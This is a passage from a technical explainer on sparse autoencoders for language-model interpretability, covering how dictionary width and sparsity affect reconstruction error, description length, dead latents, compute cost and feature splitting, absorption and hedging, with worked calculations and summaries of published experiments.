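Each token activates $k$ of the $m$ latents in a dictionary, so the average latent is active on a fraction $k/m$ of tokens. With $k = 80$ and $m = 73{,}728$, that is about one token in 900. On average, latents are therefore active less often when the dictionary is widened at a fixed $k$, and more often when $k$ is raised at a fixed width.

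Both changes reduce the reconstruction error, at very different rates. The OpenAI team trained many autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the normalised error as a function of $m$ and $k$. With $k = 32$, the fit works out to roughly

$$1.49\,m^{-0.163} + 0.199,$$

and with $k = 128$ to roughly $2.14\,m^{-0.221} + 0.177$. The table gives the explained variance that follows.

| Width $m$ | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
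|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 16 million | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| limit of the formula as $m$ grows | 0.80 | 0.82 |

For a dictionary with one million latents and $k = 32$, quadrupling the number of active latents improves reconstruction more than making the dictionary sixteen times wider. The formula applies only when $k$ is small. As $k$ approaches $d$, reconstruction becomes trivial.

Widening the dictionary also reduces error only slowly on other data. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies vectors that summarise the abstracts of scientific papers. For astronomy abstracts with $k = 16$, the normalised error was about $0.61\,m^{-0.12}$, where $m$ is the dictionary width. At that rate, doubling the width cuts the error by 8%, and halving the error would take a dictionary about 320 times wider.

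The effect on interpretability is less regular. The OpenAI team studied it on GPT-2 small with three measures:

- They described latents by short token patterns, a method cheap enough to check precision as well as recall. The patterns fitted best when the dictionary was wide and $k$ was small.
- They took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each answer. Wider dictionaries did better. Raising $k$ helped at first and then hurt.
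- They removed latents one at a time and measured how many of the model's possible next tokens this affected. A larger $k$ gave more focused effects, until $k$ reached 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the activation vector.

A smaller $k$ makes latents easier to describe by the text that activates them, but a moderately larger $k$ gives latents with clearer effects on the output.

A further test combined fidelity and interpretability in one number. The team replaced each latent's activation with the value its token-pattern description predicted, decoded the result, and measured GPT-2 small's loss when it ran on the reconstruction. An autoencoder does badly if its latents either reconstruct poorly or are hard to describe. Wider and sparser autoencoders did best. Token patterns are a very limited way to describe latents, however, so the test may favour latents that respond to particular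 words over latents for abstract ideas.

### Two useless dictionaries

Neither reconstruction fidelity nor interpretability is enough alone to judge a dictionary. For example, a dictionary could have one latent for every training vector, pointing in that vector's direction, and keep only the latent with the largest readout. Each training vector has its largest readout along its own direction, so the decoder returns it exactly. L0 and the explained variance on the training data are both 1, the best possible values. Yet the dictionary is only a copy of the data. Given a new activation vector, it returns the closest match among the training vectors without identifying anything the two have in common. Its latents might even be easy to describe, since each responds to little more than one word in one passage.

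At the opposite extreme, a dictionary can copy its input along $d$ perpendicular directions, as in the earlier example. The model's loss then does not rise, but nearly every direction is active on every input. Some interpretability scores would not reveal this failure either. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that latents in a narrow dictionary with $k = 512$ are easy to describe on average, because many are active almost everywhere.

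The first extreme also shows that the constant terms in the GPT-4 formula, 0.199 and 0.177, cannot be true limits. With enough latents spread densely over all directions, even $k = 1$ would reconstruct any vector closely. But the required width is infeasible. For unstructured data in 100 dimensions, explaining 70% of the variance with one active latent would take more than $10^{25}$ directions.

### The price of a code in bits

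To compare dictionaries that differ in both $m$ and $k$, one can ask how many bits it takes to write down a code. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose which latents are active, and each active latent also needs a number for its strength. If each number takes $B$ bits, the total is

$$\log_2 \binom{m}{k} + kB.$$

For $m = 73{,}728$ and $k = 80$, identifying the active latents takes about 900 bits. Their strengths, at $B = 7$ bits each, take another 560, for a total of about 1,460 bits. Storing the activation vector's 2,304 numbers at 7 bits each would take 16,128 bits.

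Doubling the width adds about 80 bits, one for each active latent, because each is now chosen from twice as many options. Removing one active latent saves about 17 bits, 10 to identify it and 7 to record its strength. A dictionary of twice the width therefore takes fewer bits only if it reaches the same reconstruction error with at least five fewer active latents. The extra bits also explain why comparing reconstruction errors at equal $k$ favours the wider dictionary, as the OpenAI team points out.

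*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses this to choose a dictionary, preferring the autoencoder with the shortest description among those with the same error. The rule comes from the *minimum description length* principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. The paper calculates length with the slightly looser formula $k(B + \log_2 m)$, which counts the order of the active latents although order doesn't matter. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the 768 original numbers. The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, since it explains only 93% of the variance.

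For the sparse extreme, Ayonrinde's group imagines a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They calculate that this would take 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets when the formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405, so the conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin.

A dictionary that memorises only its training data is harder to rule out by description length, because its codes are short. Naming one of 8 billion latents takes 33 bits and recording its strength takes 7, so each code takes only 40 bits. But a complete description also includes the dictionary's directions. For activation vectors of 512 numbers, each direction takes 3,584 bits, as many as the training vector it replaces. The directions of an ordinary dictionary add a negligible amount. Those of the 73,728-latent dictionary, spread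 over 500 million training vectors, add between 2 and 3 bits to each. Description length therefore exposes memorisation only if one counts the dictionary or tests the codes on new data.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their rule on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of many widths and sparsities and compared those with equal error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments or blurs, while very wide ones with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The dictionary with the shortest description lay between these extremes, and its latents resembled pen strokes that different digits share. This is encouraging, but it relies on visual inspection of the latents, and strokes are unusually obvious parts. The rule also limits how much a dictionary gains by giving common combinations their own latents, which is one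 form of feature splitting.

Experience with language models is less encouraging. Bricken and colleagues first looked for the dictionary that minimised the total information in the autoencoder and the data. They gave this up because the total did not generally track sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed. Autoencoders with hundreds of active latents and a low error could have less total information than sparser ones with a higher error. Fixing the error in advance, as Ayonrinde's group did, avoids this comparison, but researchers must then decide how much error to accept.

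Minimizing description length does not lead to a moderate width for GPT-4 either. According to the formula the OpenAI team fitted, a dictionary of 2 million latents with $k = 25$ has about the same error as one of 1 million with $k = 32$, but its codes are shorter, at about 616 bits instead of 746. The criterion therefore favors the wider dictionary. It rules out the useless extremes but gives little reason to stop at any width researchers have tried.

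### From 4,096 latents to 34 million

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different widths on a one-layer model. The dictionary with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and the widest, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. The unrecovered share thus fell from 21% to 5.5% as width increased 32-fold. Width may not account for all of this improvement, because an L1 penalty doesn't hold the number of active latents fixed. Bricken and colleagues expected each further percentage point to need more latents than the last, since the features still missing would be increasingly rare.

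Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. All three averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. The dictionaries included latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and functions that add numbers. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

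To check that the latents were more than copies of individual neurons, they compared a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Random latents also scored higher than random neurons on automated interpretability, though the better neuron descriptions in the 2026 work make that second result less certain.

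In June 2024, the OpenAI team published results for a GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens. The team found that, at a fixed $k$, a larger language model needs a wider dictionary to reach the same error. It also conceded that many of the latents, especially those for GPT-4, had no single clear meaning across random activations, as opposed to the strongest ones.

### Rare concepts

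Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their widest dictionary. For each borough, they gave the model a prompt that named it, took the five most active latents at the last token, had a language model describe each latent, and asked a person whether any description was specifically about that borough. This search would miss a borough's latent if it ranked sixth or lower or got a vague description, so 60% is probably an underestimate. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the dictionary was incomplete.

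Whether a concept has its own latent depends strongly on how often it occurs. Templeton's group tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. Common elements almost always had a latent, while obscure ones did not. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept was as likely as not to have its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The widest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so the threshold was somewhat rarer than one occurrence in 12 million words of training text. If this pattern holds, a concept that occurs once in a billion words would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

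The rule of thumb held across all three widths, which makes it more credible, but it has two limits. The text used to train the autoencoders closely resembled the text used to train Claude, so the experiment doesn't show whether the dictionary missed a feature or the model never learned it. A concept may also be present in the code without having its own latent. A latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. The dictionary would have lost no information, but a search for a New York City latent would find nothing.

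### Dead latents

A dictionary can cover rare concepts only with latents that activate. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the smallest dictionary, 2% of the latents were dead, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest. The widest had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones.

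Some of these latents may have been rarely active rather than dead. If a concept occurs at random, on average once in 12 million tokens, a sample of 10 million tokens has a 43% chance of missing it. In a dictionary of a billion latents, the same test would classify as dead most of the latents that the extra width was meant to provide.

However, rarity probably doesn't explain most of the 65%. By the same test, only 7% of the OpenAI team's 16 million latents were dead. To reduce the number of dead latents, the team initialized each latent's encoder weights to match its decoder direction and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Without any countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of the team's experiments. The two projects used different language models and sparsity levels, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but the difference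 suggests that most of Anthropic's dead latents resulted from a training problem that better methods can largely prevent.

### What width costs

A sparse autoencoder has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every pair of a latent and an activation dimension. At an expansion factor of 32, a dictionary for the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents and about 340 million weights. Korznikov and colleagues trained such a dictionary on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. That is little compute, but it covers only one layer at one sparsity. Dictionaries for all 26 layers would have 8.8 billion weights, over three times as many as the model itself.

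Sparsity does little to reduce the encoder's computation, because the encoder has to compute all $m$ readouts before it can select the largest. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the width multiplied by the number of training tokens, and wider dictionaries need more tokens. For GPT-4, the OpenAI team found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew as about $m^{0.65}$. Making a dictionary 16 times wider therefore takes about 6 times as many tokens and nearly 100 times as much computation. The team notes that this rate can't continue, because there would eventually be almost no relevant examples for each latent. If each latent instead needs a fixed number of examples of its concept, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the number of tokens grows in proportion to $m$, and making the dictionary 16 times wider takes 256 times as much computation.

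A dictionary with a billion latents would take far more compute still. It would have about 8 trillion weights for a single layer of a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

Most researchers use ready-made dictionaries of modest width. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes transcoders for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents, an expansion factor of 7. A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. The study's autoencoders had an L0 close to 100, which the publishers of the dictionary collection recommend as reasonably useful. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 and 131,072 latents, expansion factors of 8 and 32. It also uses Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection for Google's Gemma 3 models.

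Transcoders are attractive because they describe what a block computes, but they lose some fidelity. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that, at the same L0, they raised the loss of Gemma 2 2B more than autoencoders for the same block's output did.

### The error that remains

The constant terms in the OpenAI formula suggest that some of the error would remain at any practical width. The OpenAI team speculated that activation vectors contain something denser than sparse features, possibly unstructured noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself. (This is a different paper from the one on weekday circles, which Engels also led.)

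They asked how much of the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ they could predict by multiplying the activation vector $x$ by a fixed matrix. If a dictionary's only flaw is that it lacks a feature whose direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the others, the error is the part of $x$ along $u$. A matrix can compute that part exactly, so the error is *linear*.

Other errors are nonlinear. In the earlier example with three directions at 120 degrees, the autoencoder reconstructs each feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but when two occur together, it reconstructs both too weakly. A matrix that correctly predicts zero error for each feature alone must also predict zero error for their sum, so it can't predict this error.

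Engels and colleagues fitted such matrices for several hundred autoencoders from open collections for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used 150,000 activation vectors to fit each matrix and another 97,000 to test it. Each matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in its autoencoder's error, and the share was smaller for wider dictionaries.

In the middle layers, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the linear part of the error and left the nonlinear part about the same size. This fits the idea that extra latents pick up missing features and do little else. In other layers the nonlinear part seemed to shrink somewhat, though there were too few autoencoders to be sure. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear part in every layer. Engels's group extrapolated the middle-layer trend and estimated that some linear error would also remain at very large widths.

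The cause of the nonlinear part is less clear. If encoder mistakes were the main cause, as in the example with three directions, a better search for the active latents should reduce it. The group kept the trained directions and replaced the encoder with a greedy search that used the same number of latents. The total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. It therefore seems to come from the dictionary, or from features that no sum of a few fixed directions can capture, such as curved ones.

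They also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the linear part left 54%. Latents from the linear part were about 5 percentage points easier to interpret. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear part were mostly features that had no latent yet, one might expect a new dictionary to explain much more than 46% of it.

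Engels and colleagues tested how much each part of the error affects Gemma 2 9B's predictions by adding that part back to the reconstructions and running the model on them. Each part reversed a share of the rise in loss roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear error, which width barely reduces, is therefore about as important to the model's predictions, for its size, as the rest of the error.

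Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that autoencoder reconstructions raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size did, and he called the errors pathological. Later experiments by Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee explained the difference. Most random directions have little effect on a network, whereas moving an activation vector towards another real one did about as much damage as the autoencoder's errors. The errors are thus no more harmful than other realistic changes of that size, but they do change things the model uses.

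The errors are also concentrated on particular tokens, so an average explained variance can hide passages where the dictionary leaves out much of what the model represents. Engels and colleagues used the activation vector alone to predict how large the error would be, and explained 70 to 95% of the variance in error size. The tokens that a narrow dictionary reconstructed badly were mostly the same for a wide one.

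## How features split, absorb and merge as width changes

Widening a dictionary adds latents for features that had none, but it also changes what the existing latents respond to. Suppose a language model represents "dog" by one direction and "golden retriever" by another. The second feature occurs only when the first does, so the two form a *hierarchy*. A sparse autoencoder can assign such a pair to latents in three awkward ways.

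In *feature splitting*, several specific latents in a wide dictionary replace one latent of a narrower dictionary. For example, latents for retrievers, poodles and other breeds replace a single latent for dogs. In *feature absorption*, the general latent remains but does not activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. The dog latent might activate on poodles but not on retrievers, because retrievers have their own latent. In *feature hedging*, the dictionary is too narrow to have a separate latent for each of two features, and the latent for one also partly represents the other.

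| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | one per breed | "dog" and "golden retriever" | "dog" only |
| Active on a retriever | the retriever latent | the retriever latent, while the dog latent is silent | the dog latent |
| Fault | perhaps none, but no single latent covers dogs | the dog latent has a gap | the dog latent's direction tilts towards "golden retriever" |
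| Main cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure for sparsity | pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| As width grows | more of it | more of it | less of it |

### When a split reveals finer structure

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 in a narrow dictionary and several in a wider one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses this as the standard example of splitting and lists the new latents as digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ASCII text. Letters and digits are easy to tell apart, but a base64 string must be decoded to see whether it contains text or, say, an image, so the third latent revealed a distinction that a researcher would probably not have thought to look for.

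A split reveals finer structure if the network treats the parts differently, for example if later layers respond differently to encoded text and encoded images. It merely fragments a concept if the network uses what the parts have in common. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model's later layers respond to punctuation in general, the wider dictionary no longer has a latent for what they respond to.

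A split doesn't show whether the network represents the general concept, because the training objective favours splitting either way. Finding out requires intervening on the network, for instance by replacing the direction for commas with the one for full stops and checking whether later layers respond differently.

Some splits are easy to undo. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L", which together still covered the letter. They detected such splits by training a classifier on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. For L, the second latent raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01.

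### Many latents for one curved feature

Splitting has no natural stopping point when a feature is a position on a circle. As explained earlier, the sparsity penalty favours spreading many latents around the circle, and we can estimate how many.

Suppose the feature is a point on a circle of radius 1, equally likely to be anywhere, and $n$ latents point at equally spaced angles. If only the nearest latent is active and the point is at an angle $\theta$ from it, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. The average error is

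$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

Four latents leave 18% of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5% and sixteen leave 1.3%. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so adding latents always reduces it further.

Those latents may reduce error more elsewhere, depending on which other features the dictionary lacks. A latent for an ordinary feature of strength 1 that occurs on a share $p$ of tokens reduces the average error by $p$. If the circular feature occurs on a share $q$ of tokens, adding a latent to the $n$ already on the circle reduces the average error by about $2\pi^2 q/(3n^3)$. With $q$ at 1% and $p$ at one in ten million, the two reductions are equal at $n \approx 87$. A dictionary wide enough to include such rare features would therefore have the lowest error with almost 90 latents on a single circle, and a researcher might label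 each as a separate concept.

Surfaces with more dimensions need far more latents. With $n$ latents on a $D$-dimensional surface, the error falls only as about $n^{-2/D}$. For a six-dimensional surface, the same comparison gives roughly 2,500 latents, assuming a constant of proportionality of 1. If a network has many such features, its dictionary could contain far more latents than there are features and still miss rare features. How common these multidimensional features are in language models is unknown, and even the weekday circle may be seven separate directions.

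Dorrell analyses an idealised autoencoder of unlimited width, with an L1 penalty and no encoder to restrict its codes. If two latents with different directions are active on the same activation vector, a new latent that points straight at that vector gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. One optimal dictionary therefore has a latent for every *ray*, the set of points that lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias. Activation vectors rarely share an exact direction, so this dictionary is close to the memorising one described earlier, which has one latent for every training vector. The objective does not stop splitting once each of the network's features has a latent.

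### Why the penalty rewards a latent with gaps

Let $a$ be the direction for "dog" and $b$ the direction for "golden retriever". Both have length one, they are perpendicular, and both features have strength 1 when present. A poodle then gives the activation vector $a$ and a retriever gives $a + b$. (The poodle's own feature is left out to keep the example small.)

A dictionary with the true directions codes the poodle as (1, 0) and the retriever as (1, 1), with an L1 cost of 2 for the retriever. Now replace the second direction by $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one. The poodle's code is still (1, 0), but the retriever's code is now $(0, \sqrt{2})$, because

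$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} = a + b.$$

Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct both animals exactly. The second has a lower L1 penalty for a retriever, $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so training favours it. The first latent in the second dictionary represents "dog, but not golden retriever".

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce these codes. With the weight vector $a - b$, the first latent has activation 1 on the poodle and 0 on the retriever. With the weight vector $\sqrt{2}\,b$, the second has activation 0 on the poodle and $\sqrt{2}$ on the retriever.

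Training can also reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider partial absorption, where the second direction is proportional to $b + \delta a$ and the first latent's activation on a retriever is $1 - \delta$. If all directions have length one, the cost of a retriever is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to $\sqrt{2}$ at $\delta = 1$. Their proof lets the second direction grow longer, so the cost in it falls from 2 to 1, but the conclusion is the same.

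They confirmed this by training an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, it learned all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, it learned the solution with a gap, but still learned the two unrelated features correctly. Removing the L1 penalty did not help. A BatchTopK autoencoder also absorbed the general feature, because a latent it does not use on one input can reduce the error on another.

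Absorption can be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary, the absorbing latent could no longer match both features with its one fixed direction, so the general latent supplied the difference. The general latent's activation was 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone, 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and zero when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75.

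### Hierarchies in an optimal dictionary

Dorrell proves that in the idealised problem, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that activates only while another is active. The reason is a small extension of the dog example. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the activations of the dog and retriever latents, with directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ at any angle $\theta$ to each other. Whenever $z_2$ is positive, so is $z_1$, so one can shift a small amount $\varepsilon$ from one latent to the other:

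$$z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 = (z_1 - \varepsilon z_2)\,v_1 + z_2\,(v_2 + \varepsilon v_1).$$

The reconstruction stays the same, but after rescaling the second direction to length one, the penalty falls by about $\varepsilon z_2 (1 - \cos\theta)$, which is positive unless the two directions are identical. Any dictionary with a hierarchical pair can therefore be improved.

Latents that are never active together don't have this problem, because there is nothing to shift. Splitting produces such latents by giving each breed its own. Absorption also produces them, and Dorrell treats it as a kind of splitting in which one part is "dog of no breed that has its own latent".

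In a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents on text like the training data and found none that broke the optimality condition. Most pairs of rare latents would pass easily, since each latent is often active without the other. But some pairs did break the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent for French loan words is rarely active in English, but in French text it was active every time a latent for words like "as" and "like" was.

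If a wide dictionary has latents for retrievers and poodles but none for dogs in general, that is no evidence that the network lacks a general concept of dogs, because even if the network had the concept, the method would remove the general latent or keep it from firing on some dogs.

### The first-letter experiments

To find gaps in a real dictionary, researchers need to know when a latent should have been active, so Chanin and colleagues chose a property with exact labels, the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They took the residual stream at that word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the rest for testing. Then, in each Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, they found the latent closest in direction to each probe.

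No dictionary's latents classified the letters as well as the probes did. When L0 was low, the latents were usually right when active (high precision) but missed many tokens with the letter (low recall). When L0 was high, they had low precision and high recall.

One latent at layer 3 looked like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. Instead, a latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens activated. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active as the first latent usually is, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent usually does.

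Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this component. They set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had a much larger effect than removing any other. Because this could only reflect that spelling a word requires information about which word it is, they removed just the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the test. Deleting the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been using the small component along the probe.

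To measure how common this is, they identified ordinary splits, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, and counted all the latents in a split as detectors of the letter. They counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, all of these latents were inactive, and one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The *absorption rate* is the fraction of the probe's correctly classified tokens that were absorbed. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained themselves on two other models, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

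The count is conservative because it leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed direction. But first letters may be unusually easy to absorb, so the rates may not carry over to other properties. Every token with its own latent is a special case of some first letter, whereas a property such as sarcasm has fewer fixed special cases. The method also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer.

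Gaps also limit what editing latents can do. Chanin's group tried to make the model report a wrong letter by switching off the correct letter's latent and switching on another letter's. This worked better in dictionaries with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000. Even in the best dictionaries, the edit worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others.

### Nested features that training did not recover

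Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested feature hierarchies on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. At most 8 features were active on average. The features came in 128 pairs, and in a chosen share of the pairs, from none to all, the second feature occurred only with the first. Plascencia trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and 256 or 512 latents, using 20 random starts for each of ten settings.

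None of the 200 autoencoders recovered all the features. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.95. None of the autoencoders merged a pair of features into one latent either, although the best possible dictionary for a single pair is known to be the one with the direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. Reconstruction was still almost perfect, even though the median feature's cosine similarity to its best-matching latent was between about 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting.

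This result is poor evidence about absorption, because recovery failed just as badly when no features were nested. The codes also weren't sparse: counting even tiny activations, an average of between 75 and 123 latents were active, more than the 64 dimensions. The result looks more like the dictionary that copies its input than like one with gaps. Crowding is unlikely to explain the failure, because the ratio of dimensions needed to dimensions available, calculated as before, is about 0.43, compared with 1.0 for Korznikov and colleagues' data.

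Undertraining does not explain it either. Plascencia doubled the training time at one setting and trained another 3,300 autoencoders with a more common optimiser, but again saw no full recovery or merge. Doubling the width helped most, yet raised the share of features with a close match only from 0.1% to 3.6%. The experiment shows that theorems about the best possible dictionary don't always describe the one that training finds.

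### Too few latents

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. With only one latent for both, accurate reconstruction creates a different fault.

Suppose dogs appear in 25% of inputs and a fifth of them are golden retrievers, so that 20% of inputs are $a$ and 5% are $a + b$. A single latent reads the input along a direction $u = (u_a, u_b)$ of length one and writes the result back along the same direction. On average it captures

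$$0.20\,u_a^2 + 0.05\,(u_a + u_b)^2$$

of the total squared length, which is 0.30. The pure dog direction captures 0.250. The best direction has $u_b \approx 0.24\,u_a$ and captures 0.262, which reduces the error from 0.050 to 0.038. The latent therefore does better if it always adds a little "golden retriever" to its reconstruction of a dog. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder on data with these frequencies and found a tilt of about a quarter, as the calculation predicts.

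A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent this, because retrievers are always dogs, so a tilted latent is active no more often than a correct one. If the second feature can also occur without the first, a tilted latent would be active on extra inputs, and a strong enough penalty can stop the mixing.

Features that occur together less often than chance also cause mixing. The decoder's bias adds the average amount of every feature that has no latent. If "golden retriever" has no latent and is rarer than average when another feature is present, that feature's latent improves the reconstruction by subtracting a little "golden retriever". Most pairs of topics in language occur together somewhat less often than chance, so a latent in a narrow dictionary may have many small negative components that make no sense to a reader.

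Hedging changes a latent's decoder direction, whereas absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction unchanged. Chanin and colleagues used this difference to measure hedging in language models. They trained an autoencoder, added 64 latents, and continued training both the original and the enlarged version. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should lose the components that the new latents now represent. The directions did shift this way, by more than chance would explain. The shift was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536, the widest they tried.

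In one case they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent came to respond to stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a stylesheet. The theory predicts this kind of pair. However, an old latent could also shift because the new one had split off some of its cases, so the measure may not fully separate hedging from splitting.

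### The wrong number of active latents

Even a dictionary of exactly the right width mixes features if too few latents can be active at once, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). They used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at once. The features were all perpendicular, so there was no superposition. A BatchTopK autoencoder learned every feature when its L0, the average number of active latents, was also 11. Every latent mixed several features at an L0 of 5, while at an L0 of 18 some latents were wrong but many were still correct.

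The cause is the same as in hedging. A code that can use only 5 latents for 11 features has to leave out about six of them. Tilting each latent towards the features that usually occur with its own recovers some of what is missing. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. In a smaller test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8, where the true value was 2, and training moved the latents away from the correct features.

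Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0. At a low L0, such a plot would rank the correct dictionary below the mixed one. This problem is more serious than the earlier ones, where good reconstruction merely failed to show that the dictionary was correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding the right L0 by training autoencoders at several values and choosing the value that gives the least average overlap between decoder directions. This works because latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. The method found the true L0 on the artificial data. On Gemma-2-2B, they report that it agreed with the L0 at which small sets of latents best predicted labelled properties. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have an L0 that is too low.

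It is less clear that a language model has one correct L0. In the first-letter experiments, the latents for rare letters such as z classified best at the lowest L0, and those for other letters at an L0 of around 30 to 50. The recommendation also conflicts with the OpenAI team's finding that latents are easiest to describe when $k$ is small. But ease of description is not a good test for tilted directions, because a latent with a tilted direction can still be easy to describe.

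If L0 is too low, raising it should reduce both absorption and mixing. Changing the width cannot reduce both, since widening the dictionary increases absorption and narrowing it increases hedging.

### Training several widths together

Matryoshka autoencoders, which did best on the benchmark with hierarchical features described earlier, try to avoid this trade by training nested dictionaries together. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on those latents, the loss is a sum over several widths:

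$$L = \sum_{m} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m \right).$$

In the dog example, suppose the first level contains only the dog latent and the second level contains both latents. If the dog latent is inactive on a retriever, the first level reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the dog latent is active, the error is 1. The gap in the dog latent's activity thus adds 1 to the error but reduces the L1 penalties by only about $1.59\lambda$ ($\lambda$ at the first level and $0.59\lambda$ at the second). It lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.63, and a penalty that strong would also shrink the activation of an ordinary latent by about 30%.

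But the first level is a very narrow dictionary, so its dog latent hedges. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso noticed that hedging adds some of the specific feature's direction to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore multiplied the loss of the inner levels by a constant to make the two effects cancel. On artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, a constant of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents.

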